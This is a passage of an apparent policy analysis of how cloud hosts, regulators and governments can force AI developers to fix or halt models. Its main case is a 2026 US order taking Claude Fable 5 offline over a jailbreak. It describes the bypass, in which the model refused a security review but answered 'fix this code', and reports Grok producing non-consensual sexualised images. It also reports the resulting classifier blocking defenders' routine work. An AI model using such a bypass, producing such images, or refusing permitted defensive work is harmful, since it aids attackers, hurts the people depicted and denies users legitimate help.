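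As an investor, Amazon shares in Anthropic's losses, which makes it less willing to order a large halt. But up to $20 billion of its new investment depends on milestones. If any of those milestones concerned safety, Amazon could withhold money after a failure, much as a lender can under a loan covenant, without switching anything off.

Amazon has its own AI models, and some of Anthropic's customers would switch to them during a halt. Because Amazon would gain this business, Anthropic would have reason to wonder whether a safety demand from Amazon was really about competition. Anthropic also warns in its filing that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that help them compete.

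In June, Amazon took the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, bringing in a party that could halt Fable 5 everywhere at once. A host might well do that if it found its own threat to shut down a model too costly or too weak, although Amazon may have thought that a security problem was a matter for the government.

Minimum payments could make a host more willing to carry out a threat to suspend service. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, and owes much of it regardless of how much it uses their machines, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a contract let the host suspend service over a safety breach and still collect the minimum payment, a suspension would cost the host very little, so its threat would be credible. The developer would presumably refuse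 such a clause or insist on a narrow definition of a breach, and might well succeed when hosts are short of customers.

Anthropic has also made itself harder to threaten. Forlini reports that it spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can move work away from a host more easily. In the autumn of 2026 it began signing leases for dedicated data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. But other companies will manage those buildings, so they will also gain some power to halt its work.

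### Suspension clauses in standard cloud terms

Developers as large as Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, but smaller ones mostly accept a cloud company's published terms. Those terms are more specific about safety and security than SpaceX's right to give notice.

Google Cloud's terms come close to the conditional threat "fix this or I will halt the model". When Google learns that a customer is breaking its acceptable use policy, it asks the customer to correct the violation. If the customer doesn't do so within 24 hours, Google may suspend the service until it does, so the customer has a written reason to expect its service back once it complies. Google may also suspend a customer immediately in urgent cases, such as when it needs to protect its own systems or comply with the law, but it must lift the suspension once the cause is resolved.

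The 24-hour deadline suits a customer that has to delete a file or close an account. A developer can't retrain a model in a day, so it would have to add a filter or take the model offline. Acceptable use policies also mostly forbid conduct, such as fraud or spreading malicious software, and don't set a rate at which a model must refuse dangerous requests. Google would have a stronger case against a developer that distributed malicious software than against one whose model could write such software after a jailbreak.

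AWS's standard agreement gives it more power and discretion than Google has under its 24-hour clause. AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose AWS to legal liability, and a serious jailbreak might meet either test. It may also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. But the agreement is less useful for guiding repairs, because a developer can't tell from the words "security risk" how safe its model has to be. Microsoft's terms limit a suspension to what is reasonably necessary and normally require notice first.

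None of these clauses lets a cloud company choose how a customer fixes its model. Google can ask a customer to stop a violation, but the customer decides how. A cloud company that wanted the customer to retrain the model instead of adding a filter would have to negotiate a contract that required it, or threaten not to renew the existing one.

### Hosts as intermediaries for regulators

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use hosts to enforce AI rules. They compared hosts with airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and with banks, which keep records and block illegal transfers. Hosts would protect models from theft, keep records of who used large amounts of computing power, check what customers were doing with it, and cut off those who broke the rules.

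Under this arrangement, a host would no longer compare r with h − d whenever it found a violation. The government would set the rule, and a host that kept a forbidden customer would be breaking the law. The proposal also covers companies that run AI models in their own data centres, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by becoming its own host. It could still move abroad, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme would work only if many countries adopted it.

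Their examples of enforcement all restrict or stop something, so the government would have to demand any repair itself, for instance as a condition of a developer's licence. Hosts would make the government's threat more credible without gaining any say over the model.

The United States had taken a first step before the proposal appeared. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make hosts identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By late November 2026 his administration had issued its own rules blocking Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Parekh.

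The new rules presumably rely on data centres to turn customers away, much as Heim and colleagues suggested. But the rules depend on who the customer is, not how its model behaves. A Chinese developer can't regain access by closing a jailbreak, so nobody can use the rules to demand a fix. The rules may also weaken American hosts' threats to cut customers off. SemiAnalysis expects more chips to go to the United States as a result, which would lower rental prices there and make those customers harder to replace.

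### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power both to demand repairs to a model and to take it off the market. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

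The Commission usually starts by asking a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is following the rules, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards. The Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. SpaceX has no comparable right in the terms disclosed so far.

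Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to take steps to meet its legal duties. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Finally, it can ask the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. All these requests must be "necessary and appropriate", but the Act doesn't require the Commission to try the milder ones first. Only the request for risk reduction expressly depends on an evaluation, so the Act's wording sets a more specific test for requesting that kind of repair than for requesting a withdrawal.

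Before making a request, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is a legal form of veto bargaining, in which the developer proposes a repair and the Commission accepts it or asks for something else. The developer has the advantage of writing the first draft, but the Commission can test the model before responding.

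The declaration also gives the developer some assurance that compliance will end the threat. Article 93 doesn't specify when a withdrawn model may return, but it lets a developer settle the matter before a halt. EU competition law, which has used binding commitments since 2004, lets the Commission reopen a case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the company supplied misleading information. Article 93 doesn't list grounds for reopening, so it is less clear whether the declaration would still hold if someone found a new jailbreak a month later.

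Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, and it must take the developer's commitments into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

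Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A fine imposed in 2027 could therefore reach at least $1 billion. A developer certain of a $1 billion fine would make any repair that cost less than that. If it put the chance at one in four, it would make only repairs that cost less than $250 million. The Commission can carry out a threat to fine more easily than a threat to withdraw the model, because a fine leaves the model running for its users and brings in money for the public budget.

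The Commission cannot shut the model down itself, and it backs a request to withdraw the model with the same fines. A developer for which withdrawal would cost several billion dollars might be tempted to pay the fines instead. It would still be breaking EU law, and its European customers and hosts might not want to be involved. The developer could also leave the EU market altogether, which would protect Europeans but leave the model unrepaired.

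Developers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and not its enforcement powers. By early December 2026, the Commission had held those powers for four months, and a case that involves information requests, an evaluation and a dialogue could easily take longer. Developers may also adjust to the rules before the Commission opens any case, as drug companies do with the FDA.

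### Laws that go further in naming the repair

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets regulators make more specific demands. Under Article 58, a national authority can order a company to bring its use of personal data into line with the law "in a specified manner and within a specified period", or ban that use temporarily or permanently. Because it can specify the manner, the authority can choose between two repairs, which a party with only a veto can't do. But this power covers only personal data. An authority could order a developer to delete people's records from its training data, but not to close a jailbreak that helps users attack software.

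China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content in its service's answers to stop producing it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. If a provider breaks the measures and no other law sets the penalty, officials can order it to make corrections by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, so suspension normally serves to enforce an order to make corrections. "Illegal content" in China includes political speech that the government forbids, so officials can use these powers to make models censor that speech as well as to make them safer.

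### Amodei's proposals for the United States

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

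Most of these measures are powers to inspect and to refuse. The government would use its veto earlier than a host does, before the new model has users who would miss it. Schelling's work on deterrence suggests that developers would find such a threat easier to believe. To get a particular repair, officials would still have to make it a condition of approval. The resident evaluators might help with that, since they could learn about a defect while the developer was still deciding what to do. The 90-day waiting period ends automatically, so nobody has to judge whether a repair is good enough, but a developer could also wait it out and change nothing.

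David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The usual worry is that large companies can afford inspections that small rivals can't, and that companies that help write a standard will choose one they already meet.

The worry about small rivals is limited here because the plan targets a few very rich developers, though it could still burden a newcomer trying to join them. The worry about standards is more serious for anyone who wants models repaired. If the test came from the developers, a government with full power to block a training run could still get only the repairs they were already planning. Amodei's outside testers would be some protection if the developers don't choose them. A useful check on any such law would be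 whether the leading developers' current models could fail its test.

### Why lawmakers add a power to demand repairs

Article 93 gives the Commission separate powers to request risk reduction and to withdraw a model. This might suggest that lawmakers didn't trust withdrawal alone to produce repairs. If the threat of withdrawal were enough, the Commission could use it to demand changes and would hardly need a separate power to request them.

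That is weak evidence, because EU law gives another reason for the same drafting. The principle of proportionality bars an authority from using a severe measure when a milder one would be enough. A law that offered only withdrawal would leave the Commission unable to act on many moderate defects, so lawmakers would have had to include milder measures even if they thought the threat of withdrawal was very effective.

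The extra power lets the Commission ask for a repair without first persuading the developer that it would take a popular model away from millions of users. Its demand must concern the law's requirements or a systemic risk, so it has less room than a landlord to ask for money or favours as well. A developer that refuses a valid request is also breaking the law, whereas refusing SpaceX's demand only puts its lease at risk.

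In every case, the developer still makes the repair, and both the Commission and Chinese regulators depend on penalties if it refuses. An order to fix a model is therefore also a conditional threat, but the law sets the penalty and limits what the order can cover. The Commission's ability to steer a model with such an order depends on how precisely it can describe the repair it wants. A regulator that can request only "mitigation measures", and doesn't know which ones would work, will mostly approve whatever the developer proposes.

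## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic fix or withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic did neither, and the government then issued an order that took the model offline worldwide. By the time the government lifted the order 18 days later, Anthropic had built a new safety classifier and made several promises about future models.

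### The jailbreak and the demand to fix it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

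Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they used its output to write scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in other people's software.

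Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) adds that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models. Accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

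On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about what happened next. In a post reproduced in *The Once And Future Fable*, by the blogger thezvi, David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to do one or the other and that "Dario refused". Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, according to Nolan's *A warning from Amazon* (2026). But a source close to the company, cited in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said that officials gave no details in the first call and just asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

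Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and Politico reported that he resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He may well have refused to take the model down but not refused to repair it, particularly if nobody had told him exactly what to repair.

### How a ban on foreign nationals stopped the model for everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

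Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Kessler told Congress that BIS had not consulted other departments the way it does for licence applications, and didn't have to.

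US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a bank in London, a Canadian programmer in Seattle or its own foreign engineers. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m. Lutnick apparently intended this. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* cites a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei said the order meant the model couldn't stay available.

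The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Users also never receive Fable 5's weights. They send a prompt and get an answer, much as with other cloud services, which BIS has not treated as exports. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. At least one company sued over the order, on 23 June.

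These doubts didn't make the halt less effective. Anthropic could have kept the models running and risked prosecution, or gone to court and left them offline until a ruling. thezvi thought Anthropic might well win a lawsuit, but that suing would remove most of its chance of negotiating the models' return. Officials with questionable legal authority can therefore halt a model as effectively as those with clear authority if the developer can't wait for a ruling.

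The order may even have made the problem harder to fix. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that this could keep some of the researchers needed for the fix from using the models.

### From the shutdown to the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and on Monday 15 June they met officials, including the head of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. thezvi had already identified this as the main danger, because Anthropic could quickly block one technique but could never promise that nobody would find another.

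It was also unclear what would end the halt. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter in which four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restrictions and who would decide. They also asked whether the government had given Anthropic the facts behind its concern and a chance to fix the problem first.

Later talks made more progress. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a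 two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

Mythos 5 came back first even though it has weaker safeguards, which suggests that the jailbreak was not the government's only concern. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that technology ends up with the wrong people. Limiting access to a short list of trusted users reduces that risk without any change to the model. A public model has no such limit, so its safety depends much more on its safeguards.

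### The fix and the four commitments

Anthropic fixed the reported problem with a new classifier, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's paper. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may reveal some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not mention any change to the model's weights.

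CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This assessment appears to cover both versions, so it gives little indication of how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

The increase in blocked harmless requests was hard to avoid. Anthropic says in a later post that Fable 5's classifiers aren't meant to block debugging or fixing simple or already known flaws. Amazon's researchers had asked the model for much the same work, so a classifier that blocks their technique will probably also block programmers' requests to fix ordinary bugs.

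On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic also published four commitments. They go well beyond the reported jailbreak.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Connection to the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early government access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Could catch similar problems in later models |
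| Sharing information | Prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse, with the new safeguards available for independent testing | Covers future jailbreaks |
| Joint research | Dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research | None directly |
| A common standard | Work with government and industry on voluntary rules for security and testing | Could help decide when a jailbreak is serious |

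Only the classifier fixed the defect Amazon had reported. The commitments gave the government a continuing role in how Anthropic tests and releases its models, which does not appear in the known accounts of the government's first demand. This fits Eaton and Engers's point that a party with a strong enough threat can use it to obtain unrelated concessions.

Anthropic probably had to change little to keep some of the promises. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. A common standard might also protect it from another sudden order. The computing power is more clearly an expense, though Anthropic didn't say how much it would provide.

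Anthropic also had a practical reason to keep its promises. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to consider restoring the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Whether there was a defect worth fixing

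The government's case starts with the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept its abilities from the public. David Sacks argued that if those safeguards failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's abilities would get them, and that Anthropic was responsible for closing any gap, "big or small". On this view, a bypass matters even if the first people to find it get nothing dangerous from it. Administration officials also told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities.

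Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. It tried Amazon's examples on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code that Fable 5 had produced.

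These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have uncovered, because Amazon used code with known or planted flaws. thezvi suggested a better test, which would use real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models couldn't, and check whether asking Fable 5 to "fix this code" helped someone attack the software. If it did, the government would have a strong case even though Amazon's examples were harmless.

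Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to turn into an attack and to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's examples would score 0. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and officials who worry about what a jailbreak could do in the future might not accept a score based on what it has done so far.

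Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Blocking those requests would make the model worse at protecting software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely good at finding flaws and that defenders needed the best tools available.

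Anthropic did block the technique, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that no repair could work. But she was right that blocking it would make defenders' work harder. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that Fable 5 now passes routine defensive work to a weaker model. The change may even have made the public less safe, if it inconveniences many defenders and few attackers would have used the technique. This is hard to judge because Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the change blocks.

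### Why the threat failed and the halt succeeded

The demand on 12 June failed as a threat, since Anthropic neither repaired nor withdrew Fable 5 before Lutnick sent his letter. Anthropic had some reason to doubt that the order would come. The government had never used export controls in this way, President Trump had promised to regulate AI lightly, and a halt would also deprive American defenders of Mythos 5. The deadline left Anthropic little to gain by giving in, whatever Amodei thought of the odds.

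Nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice the government was telling Anthropic to take the model down or be forced to. Complying made sense only if a voluntary withdrawal would be shorter or less damaging than a forced one. For example, if each week offline caused the same loss, a one-week voluntary withdrawal would have been better than risking a three-week forced shutdown as long as Anthropic thought the chance of an order was above one in three.

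thezvi argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and disputed the reasons afterwards. That looks wise in hindsight, because the order also stopped Mythos 5 and lasted more than two weeks. But Anthropic couldn't know that a voluntary withdrawal would be brief. If officials really wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak, it might have lasted indefinitely.

After the halt, Anthropic no longer had to guess whether the government would act, only whether a fix would cost less than staying offline. It could still sell its older models, but the order applied to the company itself, so moving to another host would not have brought Fable 5 back. The fix, a new classifier, was clearly cheaper than losing its two best models for months.

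The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how the halt affected Anthropic's planned public share sale. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value 90 days after the listing from about $627 billion to nearly $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The likely damage was therefore modest, but a long halt could have been very expensive.

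The government could also check the fix, because Amazon had already done the difficult work of finding the problem and CAISI's researchers could test the result. The settlement required much less than the unbreakable safeguards officials had reportedly wanted, so either they lowered their demand or the early reports had exaggerated it.

The government's assurance was enough to get a fix, but it won't protect Anthropic from another halt. During the talks, officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and they did. But Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change", which could cover almost anything. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, so keeping its current promises won't be enough to avoid a future order. A shared severity scale might help if the government agreed to use one, because both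 sides would know in advance which jailbreaks could justify a halt.

The halt very probably caused the fix. Anthropic had publicly said that the behaviour was minor and common in other models, so it probably would not have annoyed its customers by blocking the behaviour without the order.

It is less clear how much of the repair's design the government chose. Officials identified the behaviour they wanted stopped, and Anthropic says it worked closely with them on the classifier. Public accounts don't show whether officials asked for a classifier or decided how many harmless requests it could block. The government clearly got the defect fixed, but it may have left most of the design to Anthropic.

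### Other explanations for the settlement

The two sides might have settled for reasons that had little to do with the classifier. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion. Bove argues that open hostility from the government, or the risk that it might switch off Anthropic's models again, could have interfered with those plans. This explains why Anthropic was eager to settle, and it is consistent with the view that the halt worked, because the planned listing made the halt more expensive for Anthropic and so gave the government more leverage. The same order might have achieved less against a developer that wasn't about to seek new investors.

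The government may instead have used the jailbreak as an excuse to punish Anthropic after an earlier feud with the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". CEPA, a policy institute, sees a pattern of the administration increasing the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. David Sacks denied any connection with the feud.

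The known terms of the settlement are some evidence against this explanation. They concern security testing, jailbreaks and reports of misuse, and Anthropic does not appear to have made concessions on military uses. Hostility could still explain why officials acted so abruptly and why, according to Rozenshtein, they reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. An administration official gave Axios a different reason for not restricting other models, saying that none on the market had reached Mythos's level.

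Officials may also have wanted more control over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged officials' trust and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and why the government first restored it only for approved organisations, but not why Anthropic had to build a new classifier for Fable 5.

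Finally, the government may have needed a way to end the halt without admitting that it had overreacted, and the new classifier would have provided one. The order had angered security professionals and allied governments, raised awkward legal questions and taken useful tools away from American defenders. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could also reduce confidence in the country's AI industry. Even if this explanation is right, the threat of a longer halt would have helped officials obtain the classifier, although they might have accepted a weaker one.

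The most likely explanation combines several of these. The government had enough leverage to get Anthropic to make a change it thought unnecessary, and the planned share listing increased that leverage. The halt was also increasingly hurting the government, which probably helped Anthropic limit the change to a narrow repair. It is impossible to tell from the public record how much officials cared about the classifier itself compared with Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation.

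### Effects on other developers and governments

The shutdown of Fable 5 seems to have influenced OpenAI too. Soon afterwards, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government and delay the full public launch, because the administration had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since an executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models.

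In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The halt had made later threats more believable. *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system that the government denies having, with rules that officials seem to improvise.

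A reputation for acting suddenly may also harm safety. Moussouris warned that other American developers now felt pressure to make their safeguards too strict to avoid similar treatment. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the order could make developers less open with the government about their models.

Foreign governments had no part in the decision, though their citizens lost access too. British prime minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the Trump administration refused. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Advisers to Andy Burnham, whom many expected to become the next British prime minister, were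 working on a plan for Britain to depend less on American technology companies.

Building a substitute would be difficult. thezvi points out that a European model would help only if it were much better than the American models still available during the halt, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Businesses could act faster, and Alex Stamos, a security executive who organised the open letter, said they were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and setting up open-weight models.

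This could weaken the US government's ability to get models fixed. Kahn notes that the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that users who run their own copies can easily remove the classifiers. The June order could force a change to Fable 5 only because Anthropic controlled access to it.

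## Other threats to cut off AI products, from 2023 to 2026

Few threats against AI products have ended in a worldwide halt like Fable 5's. In six other disputes, the developer risked losing one app store, one country, one supplier or one large customer. Apple, several national regulators, a cloud host, payment companies and the Pentagon made the threats or carried them out. Their demands ranged from a new privacy notice to the removal of limits on military use.

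### Apple's private threat to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which SpaceX now owns. It is available in its own app and on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature, and users soon found that Grok would undress people in photographs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users made millions of sexualised images of adults and children without consent.

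Three US senators publicly urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. Apple said almost nothing in public, but it told the senators in a letter on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained, that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had asked for a plan to improve moderation. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* says that Apple rejected a first update because the changes didn't go far enough. Apple then accepted a revised X app but rejected the revised Grok app, warning that it could remove Grok from the store. After more changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

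Apple applied a rule that forbids "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. The rule doesn't specify how often a chatbot must refuse requests, so xAI had to learn what Apple would accept by submitting versions and seeing which it rejected. Rejecting a version took Apple little effort, but it left the old, defective version on people's phones. Only the warning about removal put much pressure on xAI, and Grok's website would have kept running even if Apple had removed the app.

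In January, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of photographs of real people, and blocked image generation in some countries. The Next Web suggests that Apple's demands explain these changes. The demands probably contributed, but regulators in Europe and Asia were also pressing xAI at the time.

#### What tests of Grok found

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine of the agency's journalists gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, saying that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%), according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance.

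The journalists also tried identical or nearly identical requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. Other developers evidently knew how to block such requests, so xAI could probably have done much more. However, the journalists didn't ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and its safeguards against those may have been better.

Apple had approved Grok by the time it wrote its letter, two days after the last of these tests. Either the approved version still complied with many such requests, or xAI greatly improved it at the last moment. Later findings make the first explanation more likely. In April, NBC News documented dozens of new cases from March, although the total number of images had fallen sharply since January. Some users had found ways to get Grok to put women in towels, sports bras or tight costumes.

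In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the images disappeared soon after journalists asked about them. Clubic adds that SpaceX had told investors its legal risks from Grok exceeded 460 million euros.

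Apple therefore got a large reduction in the number of images but not a reliable fix. It may have settled for this because it didn't want to remove Grok. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites an investigation that put Apple and Google's combined revenue from apps that can make fake nudes at $3.9 billion, and counts Grok among those apps. Sherman campaigns against such apps, and the figure doesn't show how much came from Grok. Critics quoted in heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* believe Apple would have treated a small developer more strictly. Apple and Google still offered Grok in December.

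xAI also had a reason to do as little as possible. In November two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). They represent Oregon and Virginia, and they allege that xAI deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. If they are right, a full fix would have cost xAI some of its appeal to those users as well as engineering time.

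### National blocks of Grok

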